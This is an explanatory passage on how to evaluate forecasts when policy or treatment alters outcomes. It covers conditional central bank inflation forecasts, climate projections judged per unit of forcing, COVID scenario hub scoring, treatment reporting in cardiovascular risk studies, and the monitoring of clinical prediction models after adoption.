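Placement is still an imperfect measure of risk. The same agency decides on placements, and staff who had access to the same history may have been more willing to remove a child whose file looked bad. Placement also happens after the agency has intervened, whereas the forecast concerns families it leaves alone. The check therefore supports one forecast's ranking over the other's, but it cannot show that a forecast of 0.30 means a 30 per cent chance of another referral if the agency does not investigate.

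## Forecasts of economies, climate and epidemics, where only one history occurs

The corrections so far mostly use people who followed the target policy to represent similar people who did not. Suppose the Bank of England forecasts inflation on the assumption that its interest rate stays at 4 per cent, and then raises the rate. Britain is the only case and it did not follow the target policy, so its weight is zero and positivity fails completely.

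An evaluator could treat each quarter as a separate case and keep the ones in which the interest rate did not change. But there may be few of these, and central banks tend to leave rates alone when inflation is under control, so the evaluator would have to use calm quarters to judge forecasts for turbulent ones.

### Splitting the error

Evaluators usually try to separate two errors instead. Let f(assumed) be the forecast for the assumed policy and f(actual) the forecast the same model would have given for the policy that was followed. Then

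outcome − f(assumed) = [outcome − f(actual)] + [f(actual) − f(assumed)].

The first bracket is the error in the forecast given the policy, and the second is the error due to assuming the wrong policy.

Suppose the forecast was 3.0 per cent inflation with the rate held at 4 per cent, but the bank raised the rate to 5 per cent and inflation came in at 2.4 per cent. If the model implies that the increase lowers inflation by 0.5 points, the forecast under the actual policy, f(actual), is 2.5 per cent. The difference in policy then accounts for 0.5 points of the 0.6-point miss, and the remaining 0.1 is error in the forecast itself.

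But the second bracket comes entirely from the model. If the increase lowered inflation by only 0.2 points, inflation would have been 2.6 per cent with the rate unchanged, and the original forecast was 0.4 points too high. The model would then have overstated the effect of interest rates, which masked most of the error in its forecast.

### Interest rates that the central bank did not follow

Economists often test a forecast by asking whether anything known when it was made predicts its errors. If something does, the forecaster could have used that information better. Faust and Wright (2006) explain in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* why this test can go wrong when a forecast assumes a particular interest-rate path. If everybody expects rates to rise, a correct forecast of inflation at unchanged rates will predictably be higher than actual inflation, and the test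 would count that error as a fault.

Their solution is to add the gap between assumed and expected rates to the regression:

forecast − outcome = γ × (information known at the time) + β × (assumed rate − expected rate) + noise.

The full version has a separate β for each quarter of the path. The β terms account for errors due to the assumed path, and the forecast passes if γ is zero. The expected rate comes from prices in markets where traders bet on future interest rates.

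A second version replaces expected rates with the rates that followed. Those rates also responded to surprises that moved inflation, so the evaluator uses only the part of the gap that was predictable when the bank made the forecast. This is an instrumental-variable method, like the one that used strict and lenient judges.

| Test | When it is valid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test | The assumed path is close to the expected one, or rates have little effect within the forecast period |
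| Rate gap taken from market prices | The bank's forecasts respond in proportion to modest rate gaps, and the bank and the markets expect the same rates |
| Rate gap taken from later rates, with instruments | The same proportional response, and information available at the time predicts the gap well |

Faust and Wright applied the tests to 85 forecasts by Federal Reserve staff from 1988 to 1999 and 22 by the Bank of England from 1998 to 2003. For American inflation two quarters ahead, the ordinary test strongly rejected the forecasts, and a constant and the forecast itself explained 23 per cent of the squared errors. When the regression also included the market rate gap, the test rejected the forecasts even more strongly, but the constant and the forecast explained only a further 1 per cent, so the remaining fault was small.

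That may understate the forecasters' errors. The regression estimates β freely, so it can attribute a forecasting mistake to the assumed path if the mistake tends to occur when markets expect rates to change.

The instrumental-variable version found much less evidence against the forecasts. Beyond the first quarter or two, the instruments predicted the gaps poorly, and no result that allowed for this weakness was significant at the 5 per cent level. There was still some evidence against the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts for the current quarter, where the instruments were strong. With only 22 British forecasts, failing to detect a problem is weak evidence that the forecasts were good. In the journal version (2008), Faust and Wright warn that bad forecasting may go undetected for longer when a bank publishes only conditional forecasts.

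An evaluator with access to the model can instead feed in the path that occurred. *Evaluating conditional forecasts from vector autoregressions* does this to test whether models that predict several economic series from their past values are properly specified. Using the actual path removes the error in the assumed path, but the actual path is also evidence of what else was happening. A rate increase may be a sign of surging inflation, so a model can use it to forecast well without getting the effect of interest rates right.

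### Does the assumed path matter in practice?

Some central banks have published forecasts for two interest rate paths at once, so the two can be compared more directly. In *The empirical (ir)relevance of the interest rate assumption for central bank forecasts*, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2013) compared forecasts from the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank that assumed unchanged rates with forecasts from the same banks that assumed the rates markets expected. They found virtually no significant differences in accuracy. They conclude that the objection to ordinary tests is correct in theory but matters little in practice.

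I think this supports a narrower conclusion. The two forecasts share nearly everything except the rate path, so the difference between them shows how much effect the bank thinks interest rates have. If the bank wrongly thinks they have little effect, the two forecasts will be about equally accurate, and neither will show what a different policy would do. Large shocks to inflation could also hide a real difference in accuracy in a decade or so of quarterly data.

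The direction of the path error can still be informative. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, shows that markets have predicted British interest rates poorly. They expected increases in 2010–11 that never came, and in recent years they have expected looser policy than the Bank of England adopted. From 2019 to 2023, inflation was on average 1.4 percentage points above the Bank's forecast of a year earlier. Looser policy would normally have pushed inflation higher still. In the quarters when markets expected policy to be looser than it was, the wrong path therefore can't explain why the forecasts were too low, and it probably made them look more accurate than they were.

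Coroneo compared the Bank with about 30 professional forecasters using ordinary tests, and nearly every comparison showed no significant difference. Both may have relied on the same market path. If so, the comparison is fairer, but the forecast with the better score may still not be the better forecast for that path, for the same reason that the wrong forecast scored better among the thousand patients.

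The European Central Bank has gone further in splitting its errors. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (2024), Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues recalculated forecasts as if staff had known the actual values of interest rates, oil prices, foreign demand and the other inputs they had to assume. The table shows the typical error that remained, as a share of the original error, for 2012 to early 2024.

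| Assumptions corrected | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil prices | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| All market-based assumptions | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All assumptions studied | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The market-based assumptions, which include interest rates, together improve very little on oil alone, so by this calculation the assumed monetary policy was a minor source of error. Most of the gain came from oil and conditions abroad, which the bank does not set.

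The adjustment uses the bank's own models to estimate the effect of each assumption. It made the forecasts more accurate, which is some evidence that the estimated effects are roughly right taken together. It doesn't test the effect of interest rates separately, and adjusting for foreign prices may improve accuracy partly because the same shocks hit the euro area.

The split is less reliable for the recent surge in inflation. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2022) attributed about three quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions, notably about energy prices. In a later breakdown, the ECB (2023) had to assume that gas and electricity prices feed into inflation in proportion to an oil shock. The 2024 study left out gas prices.

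### Warming per unit of forcing

Climate projections depend on future emissions, which climate scientists can't be expected to predict. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

They used two tests. The first compares projected and observed warming over time. The second divides the warming by the change in *forcing*, the push on the Earth's energy balance from greenhouse gases and other influences. For ease of reading, they multiply the result by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

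3.7 watts per square metre × change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing.

A model with the right physics but the wrong emissions should fail a test of warming over time and pass a test of warming per unit of forcing. A projection passed a test if the 95 per cent interval for its difference from observations included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test, and 14 passed the second.

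The best-known case is the middle scenario, B, that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent, but its forcing also rose 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of the actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves roughly 21 per cent too much warming per unit of forcing, so the wrong forcing explains a little over half of the error. The remainder is within the uncertainty, and part of it arises because the models report air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature at sea, which has warmed more slowly.

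The adjustment did not improve every projection. Hausfather and colleagues also give each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no change.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A (high emissions) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B (middle) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
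| Hansen 1988, scenario C (low emissions) | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mitchell's projection was right partly by luck. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong, and gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled in the comparison with the temperature record, but the second test exposed them.

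The average skill is the same on both tests even though four more projections passed the second, perhaps partly because the second is easier to pass. There is no direct record of total forcing, so the second test uses 1,000 estimates of its history, and that extra uncertainty widens many of the intervals. The rise from 10 to 14 passes is therefore weaker evidence for the models' physics than it looks. The projections also cover overlapping periods of one planet's climate, so they are far from 17 independent tests.

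The adjustment fails for scenario C. All three Hansen scenarios come from the same model, so their ratios of warming to forcing should be similar. But in scenario C the ratio increases after 2000, because forcing stops rising while temperature keeps rising as the oceans respond to earlier forcing. The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which is reasonable when forcing rises steadily at about the observed rate. It is least reliable for sharp emission cuts, the kind of policy a government might most want to evaluate.

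The second test doesn't cover the whole chain from policy to temperature either. It starts at forcing, so it leaves out any error in estimating how much forcing a given emissions policy would cause.

### Weeks when the epidemic stayed near the scenario

In the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, modelling teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths several months ahead. The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two assumptions, for example about vaccine uptake or a new variant. Four to nine teams took part in each round, and the hub combined their probabilities into one projection.

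In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the hub's projections only where the scenario resembled what happened.

1. They dropped all the weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated passed half of national infections. This removed 20 per cent of the projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to the recorded vaccine uptake and variant characteristics, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them.

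This left 31 per cent of the scenario-week combinations. Unanticipated variants made the scenarios out of date in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection (median 16).

The teams gave their forecasts as ranges, so the natural check on calibration is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. A 95 per cent interval should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time.

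| Outcome | Coverage of 95% intervals, combined projection | Median coverage, individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

Combining the models clearly helped. The paper's abstract describes coverage as "near target levels", which seems too favorable, since outcomes fell outside the intervals about four times as often as they should have.

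Some of the misses were clearly due to errors in the models, not in the scenario assumptions. In the mid-2021 rounds, the values assumed for the Delta variant's transmissibility bracketed most later estimates, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during a lull in cases.

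In other rounds the split is less certain. If the models were well calibrated and the researchers had picked the right scenarios, the selected weeks should have had the best scores. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection for a less realistic scenario, or one that continued after a new variant appeared, was closer to what happened, presumably because errors in the scenario and the model offset each other.

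### What the selection can bias

Selecting weeks resembles the subset score, and it can distort the results in several ways.

Dropping the later weeks leaves more short-range projections, which are usually easier. Choosing the closest scenario afterwards also gives the hub several attempts, while an ordinary forecaster gets one. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The hub's error score was 39 to 58 per cent lower than that of a simple forecast that assumed the epidemic would stay at its current level, but part of this advantage may come from the selection. The hub did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which used newer data for most of the period.

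The cut-off can also make the models look worse. A variant that accounts for 40 per cent of infections may already be driving a surge, but those weeks stay in the evaluation, so some of the scenario's error is counted as the model's. Assumptions that the researchers could not check have the same effect. The researchers found no suitable data on compliance with restrictions such as distancing, so they treated the scenarios as equally realistic on that point.

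A third problem is closer to confounding. Suppose a scenario assumes that a state keeps restrictions light. The state will probably stick to that policy if infections stay low and abandon it if they surge. The weeks that match the scenario would then be mostly mild ones, and a correct projection for light restrictions would look too pessimistic. Vaccine uptake, which the hub's evaluation did use for selection, could also respond to a surge.

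Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models afterwards with the assumptions that turned out to be true. This would keep all the weeks and avoid choosing among scenarios. The teams would have to freeze their models when they made the original projections, since revisions made after the wave could draw on the outcomes being predicted.

### The difference between two policies

A perfect score under the policy that was adopted does not show that a model is right about the policy's effect. Suppose two models both project 1,000 deaths with a vaccination campaign, but without it one projects 1,200 and the other 3,000. The campaign goes ahead and 1,000 people die. Both models score perfectly, but the first implies that the campaign saved 200 lives and the second implies that it saved 2,000.

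Howerton and colleagues note that a decision about an intervention depends on this contrast, but they do not try to assess it. Recent work in economics has the same gap. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) calculates how the economy would develop under alternative central bank policies, but does not establish when its results would match the true effects of those policies. *Economic World Model* (2026) runs a simulated economy with and without an intervention, keeping the starting point and random draws the same. This isolates the intervention's effect inside the simulation, but as the paper states, such responses "have no observed ground truth".

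Evidence about the difference must come from other sources. A vaccine trial, for example, could show whether both epidemic models use a realistic figure for protection against death, but it would not settle how much the campaign slowed the spread of infection or how people would have behaved without it.

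## How forecasts are validated and monitored in practice

To correct a score for treatment, an evaluator has to know who received treatment and when. Published validation studies often leave out this information, even for the heart disease forecasts that doctors use to decide on statins and blood-pressure drugs.

### What published studies record

*Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 articles published between 1967 and June 2013 on forecasts of cardiovascular disease in the general population. 146 of them tested an existing forecast on new people.

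| What the validation articles reported | Articles (of 146) |
|---|---|
| Use of any medication | 62 |
| Treatment at the start of the study only | 55 |
| Leaving treated people out of the analysis | 38 |
| Counting surgery as part of the outcome | 35 |
| Changes in medication during follow-up | 0 |

Leaving out people who already take a drug does not account for those who start it later, and there can be many of them. The reviewers suspect that some researchers ignored statins because few participants took them at the start. In a later validation study that did report changes, statin use rose from 10 to 64 per cent over ten years.

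Of the articles published up to 2008, 56 per cent mentioned treatment at all, compared with 83 per cent of those published from 2009. But only three of the 302 articles reported changes in medication during follow-up. The search is old, and it covers only what researchers reported, which may be less than they knew. The reviewers add that three prominent later tools, including QRISK3, made no allowance for treatment started during follow-up.

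Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of forecasts for intensive care patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, but the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. These data include no outcomes without ECMO, and none for patients whom doctors judged unsuitable for it.

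*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* covers health research up to the end of 2019. Its searches found about 5,000 papers, of which 13 qualified. Keogh and van Geloven take the review to show that none of the 13 assessed target performance, even though these studies set out to predict risk under a stated treatment. The reviewers themselves give no count, but they write that the papers "by-passed" the problem by relying on errors for the outcomes that happened. One of the 13 simulated outcomes for real patients so that the right answers would be known.

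In the guide to their ipeval software, van Egeraat and colleagues cite the same review as recent evidence that researchers rarely do this kind of validation. The review is good evidence about practice before 2020, but it can't show how much practice has changed since.

### The case for the uncorrected score

Ignoring treatment is sometimes the right choice. Pajouheshnia and colleagues separate *guided* treatments, which the forecast is meant to help doctors decide on, from *background* treatments, which are all others. They regard background treatment as part of the setting. If doctors will keep giving it in the same way, the forecast is about patients' outcomes with that treatment, and the evaluator should score it against those outcomes. Correcting for background treatment would test the forecast under conditions that no future patient will face. The uncorrected score also uses every patient's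 outcome and doesn't require assuming exchangeability.

One example is a forecast of kidney patients' six-month mortality without a transplant, which doctors would use to decide who gets a transplant. All the patients have dialysis, and some also receive a transplant. Dialysis is a background treatment, whereas the forecast guides transplant decisions, so the evaluator should correct for transplants only. The target policy is then "no transplant, dialysis as usual".

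Some treatments are harder to classify. Stopping smoking is guided treatment if a doctor advised it because of a high forecast, but many people stop without that advice, and records rarely distinguish the two cases.

The argument depends on care staying the same. In the thousand-patient example, the existing-care forecast gives high-risk patients a risk of 0.25 because doctors treat three quarters of them. At a hospital that treats half of such patients, their risk would be 0.30 and the O:E ratio in that group would be 1.20. At a hospital that treats nine in ten, the ratio would be 0.88. These are real errors in a forecast of risk under existing care, so adjusting it to each hospital would be reasonable, but the same adjustment would make a forecast of untreated risk inaccurate.

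The argument fails when doctors use the forecast to change the treatment in question. *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out that individualizing treatment means changing the treatment policy, so accuracy under the old policy does not make a forecast safe to act on.

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that a doctor can't tell from a high risk under current care whether more intensive treatment would help, because the forecast does not give the patient's risk under that treatment. Acting on a low risk is more dangerous, as the example of asthma patients with pneumonia showed. The researchers also object that "current care" is often too poorly defined to know what it would mean for a particular patient. They would keep such forecasts for other purposes, such as planning care or offering psychological support.

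### After a hospital adopts a forecast

A forecast that was accurate under existing care can become wrong when doctors start to act on it. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the *prediction paradox*, and machine learning researchers usually call it *performativity*.

Suppose the hospital with the thousand patients adopts the correct forecast of untreated risk and treats everyone above 0.30. On average, 140 events will occur where the forecast predicts 220, giving an O:E ratio of 0.64. Among patients with a forecast of 0.40, only 20 per cent will have the event. If the hospital then refits the forecast to the new records, these patients will get a forecast of 0.20, which is below the treatment threshold. The hospital will stop treating them, and the average number of events will rise back to 220.

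The AUC can also mislead in the other direction, by rising when patients are harmed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It forecasts six-month survival and treats only those with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients radiotherapy was helping.

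Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, 100 have fast-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. Six-month survival is 60 per cent in the slow-growing group and 40 per cent in the fast-growing group, and the forecast has an AUC of 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20 per cent. Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

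Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means for two groups of patients when the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody.

| Whom the hospital treats after adoption | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
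| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals usually treated some patients of each kind before, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The table also assumes the mix of patients stays the same and nothing else affects their outcomes. Still, the table is enough to show that a forecast can be unsafe even when its AUC is stable or rising.

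They also prove that, in the same setting, if a forecast is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after adoption, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. The forecast has therefore made no difference to patients' outcomes. Perfectly stable calibration is a bad sign for a forecast meant to improve treatment, although it is useful for planning hospital beds.

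This result concerns uncorrected calibration. Among the thousand patients, 0.40 is still the correct forecast of untreated risk for the high-risk group, however many of that group the hospital treats. A monitoring team should therefore track how well the forecasts predict untreated risk, but adopting the forecasts removes much of the evidence needed to measure this.

### Watching only the untreated patients

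Weighting is difficult once doctors are using a forecast. Their trust in it changes over time, so the treatment propensities change too, and if they follow it strictly, no untreated high-risk patients will be left to weight. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes tracking calibration among untreated patients without weights. This approach doesn't work for the AUC, which depends on the mix of patients, but it works for calibration if either of two conditions holds.

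The first assumption is exchangeability among patients with the same forecast, after adjusting if necessary for other recorded facts that doctors used. The second allows hidden confounding as long as the bias it causes at each forecast value stays constant over time, because a constant bias cancels out when measuring change.

The earlier example with unrecorded frailty illustrates the second condition. The untreated high-risk patients had an event frequency of 0.28, while the true untreated risk for the whole high-risk group was 0.40. Suppose a new infection adds 0.10 to everybody's risk. If doctors go on choosing patients as before, the frequency among the untreated rises to 0.38, which captures the full increase even though the level is still too low. If doctors also become better at spotting frailty, so that only 10 of the 100 untreated patients are frail instead of 20, the frequency rises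 only to 0.34 and the monitor misses part of the increase. When the researchers simulated a violation of this kind at the same time as the change in risk, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30 per cent.

Their monitor is a version of the *cumulative sum chart* from factory quality control. It adds up the differences between outcomes and expected risks, patient by patient, from every possible starting date. It signals an alarm when the largest sum passes a limit, which the evaluator sets to keep false alarms rare.

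A hospital takes longer to detect a change in untreated risk when it relies heavily on the forecast to decide whom to treat, because fewer high-risk patients go untreated. Suppose the untreated risk of these patients rises from the forecast 0.40 to 0.50. Each untreated high-risk patient then adds 0.10 on average to the sum of outcomes minus forecasts, so 100 of them add 10, with a standard deviation of 5. If the hospital used to leave 100 such patients untreated in every thousand and now leaves 20, it needs 5,000 patients instead of 1,000 to collect the same evidence.

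Feng and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with three levels of trust in the forecast. Treatment was unrelated to the forecast at the first level, and the chance of treatment equalled the forecast risk at the second. At the third, doctors treated nearly all patients with a forecast risk above 50 per cent and almost none below it. Trust made little difference when risks changed most at both ends of the scale, but more trust delayed the alarm substantially when they changed most among high-risk patients. The researchers therefore suggest deliberately adding information, for example by randomly withholding the algorithm's recommendation for some patients where that is ethical.

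Regular refitting also delays alarms, but it does so by correcting the model. After a large change in risk, the typical alarm came 80 patients later with refitting. After a small change, refitting often corrected the model first, so the alarm went off in fewer than half of the runs. The hospital has to use separate patients for refitting and monitoring.

The researchers also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a forecast of nausea and vomiting after the operation. They counted two or more anti-sickness drugs as treatment. An alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

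This is a useful demonstration but weak evidence that the forecast had got worse. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 20 per cent. They also assumed exchangeability given the forecast alone, but there is little reason to expect treatment to have followed the forecast, because no anaesthetist had used it. They suggest, among other explanations, that the department had changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs. That could have altered which patients went without them and so set off the alarm, even if the forecast was as good as before.

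### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several monitors for a forecast of unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. The treatment is an early follow-up appointment. In their simulations, risks rise after the first 500 patients, and the monitor should notice. They tried three criteria:

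- whether the predictive values, the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out right, stay above a threshold overall;
- whether they stay above a threshold in each of several subgroups;
- whether the forecasts are over-confident in any subgroup.

The first two criteria need inverse probability weights. The third compares each outcome with the forecast for the treatment the patient received, so it needs no weights. The researchers ran each criterion once with doctors choosing the treatment and once with random assignment, and added an uncorrected monitor for comparison.

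The uncorrected monitor gave the fastest alarm when risks changed for all patients, partly because the predictive value of a high forecast had already dropped when doctors began to act on it, but it was among the slowest in other settings. The over-confidence criterion was consistently the best of the corrected ones. Random assignment gave more patients an appointment, so it sped up detection when the change affected risk with an appointment and slowed it down when the change affected risk without one.

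The best criterion detects only over-confident forecasts, meaning those closer to 0 or 1 than the true risk. For a forecast of 0.40, the monitor reacts if the true risk rises to 0.50, but not if it falls to 0.20. Most medical risks are below 0.5, so a hospital that used only this monitor could keep treating people whose risk without treatment had fallen substantially. The simulations also had no hidden confounder, so they do not show how well the observational versions would work with one.

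*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of work on performativity, lists another approach, which aims to determine whether the forecast itself or something external caused a change in the data. Knowing the cause would help a team decide whether to refit the forecast or leave it alone.

None of these monitors measures whether patients are better off. Both van Geloven and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing that with a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which hospitals or doctors get the forecast and then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the others. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption is cheaper, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the result. A cluster-randomized trial tests the forecast together with the way doctors use it, so it could show a benefit even if a forecast of 0.40 did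 not mean a 40 per cent risk.

### What guidance asks authors to report

The main reporting checklist for medical forecasts is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. It has 27 items and replaces a version from 2015. Three of its requirements bear on treatment:

- describe the forecast's intended purpose in the care pathway and its intended users (item 3b);
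- give details of any treatments received and how the analysis handled them, "if relevant" (item 6c);
- report the treatments received among the characteristics of the participants (item 20b).

A study that met these requirements would be clearly better than most of the heart-risk articles. But the checklist covers only reporting, and Collins and colleagues state that it does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. Researchers could comply by writing that their forecast is for decisions about statins and that they ignored statins people started during follow-up. A careful reader would see the problem, but the checklist does not require them to fix it.

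Van Geloven and colleagues want authors to state which risk the forecast estimates, including whether it assumes past, present or future use of the treatment. They propose adding this to TRIPOD and to PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies. A sufficient statement might be "ten-year risk of a heart attack if the patient never starts a statin, with other care as usual". Pajouheshnia and colleagues also ask authors to report how many people had each treatment at the start, which treatments people took during follow-up and for how long.

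Van Amsterdam and colleagues found a similar gap in documents from the American and European medicines regulators, where plans for monitoring AI software after approval centre on predictive performance. The researchers would also monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

### What the ipeval software does

In May 2026, van Egeraat, van Geloven and Keogh (2026) released version 0.1.0 of ipeval, a free R package that saves evaluators from programming the weighted scores themselves. The user supplies the forecasts, the validation data, the treatment of interest and the variables that explain treatment. The package fits the propensity model, computes the AUC, Brier score and O:E ratio, and draws a calibration plot. It handles yes-or-no and time-to-event outcomes, and can produce confidence intervals by resampling.

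By default, the package also prints the causal assumptions and the fitted propensity model next to the scores, with a reminder to check the weights for outliers. This is sensible because users who see "conditional exchangeability" above every result are less likely to forget that the scores depend on it. But the package can't check that assumption, and users can switch the message off.

The May 2026 release covers a choice between two treatments at a single point in time. Van Egeraat and colleagues list competing risks (such as death from another cause) and treatment over several visits as future work. The separate guide to longitudinal interventions, with its five visits, therefore seems to describe a later version. An evaluator could use the May release to test a forecast for "no statin today and usual care afterwards", but not one for "no statin for ten years".
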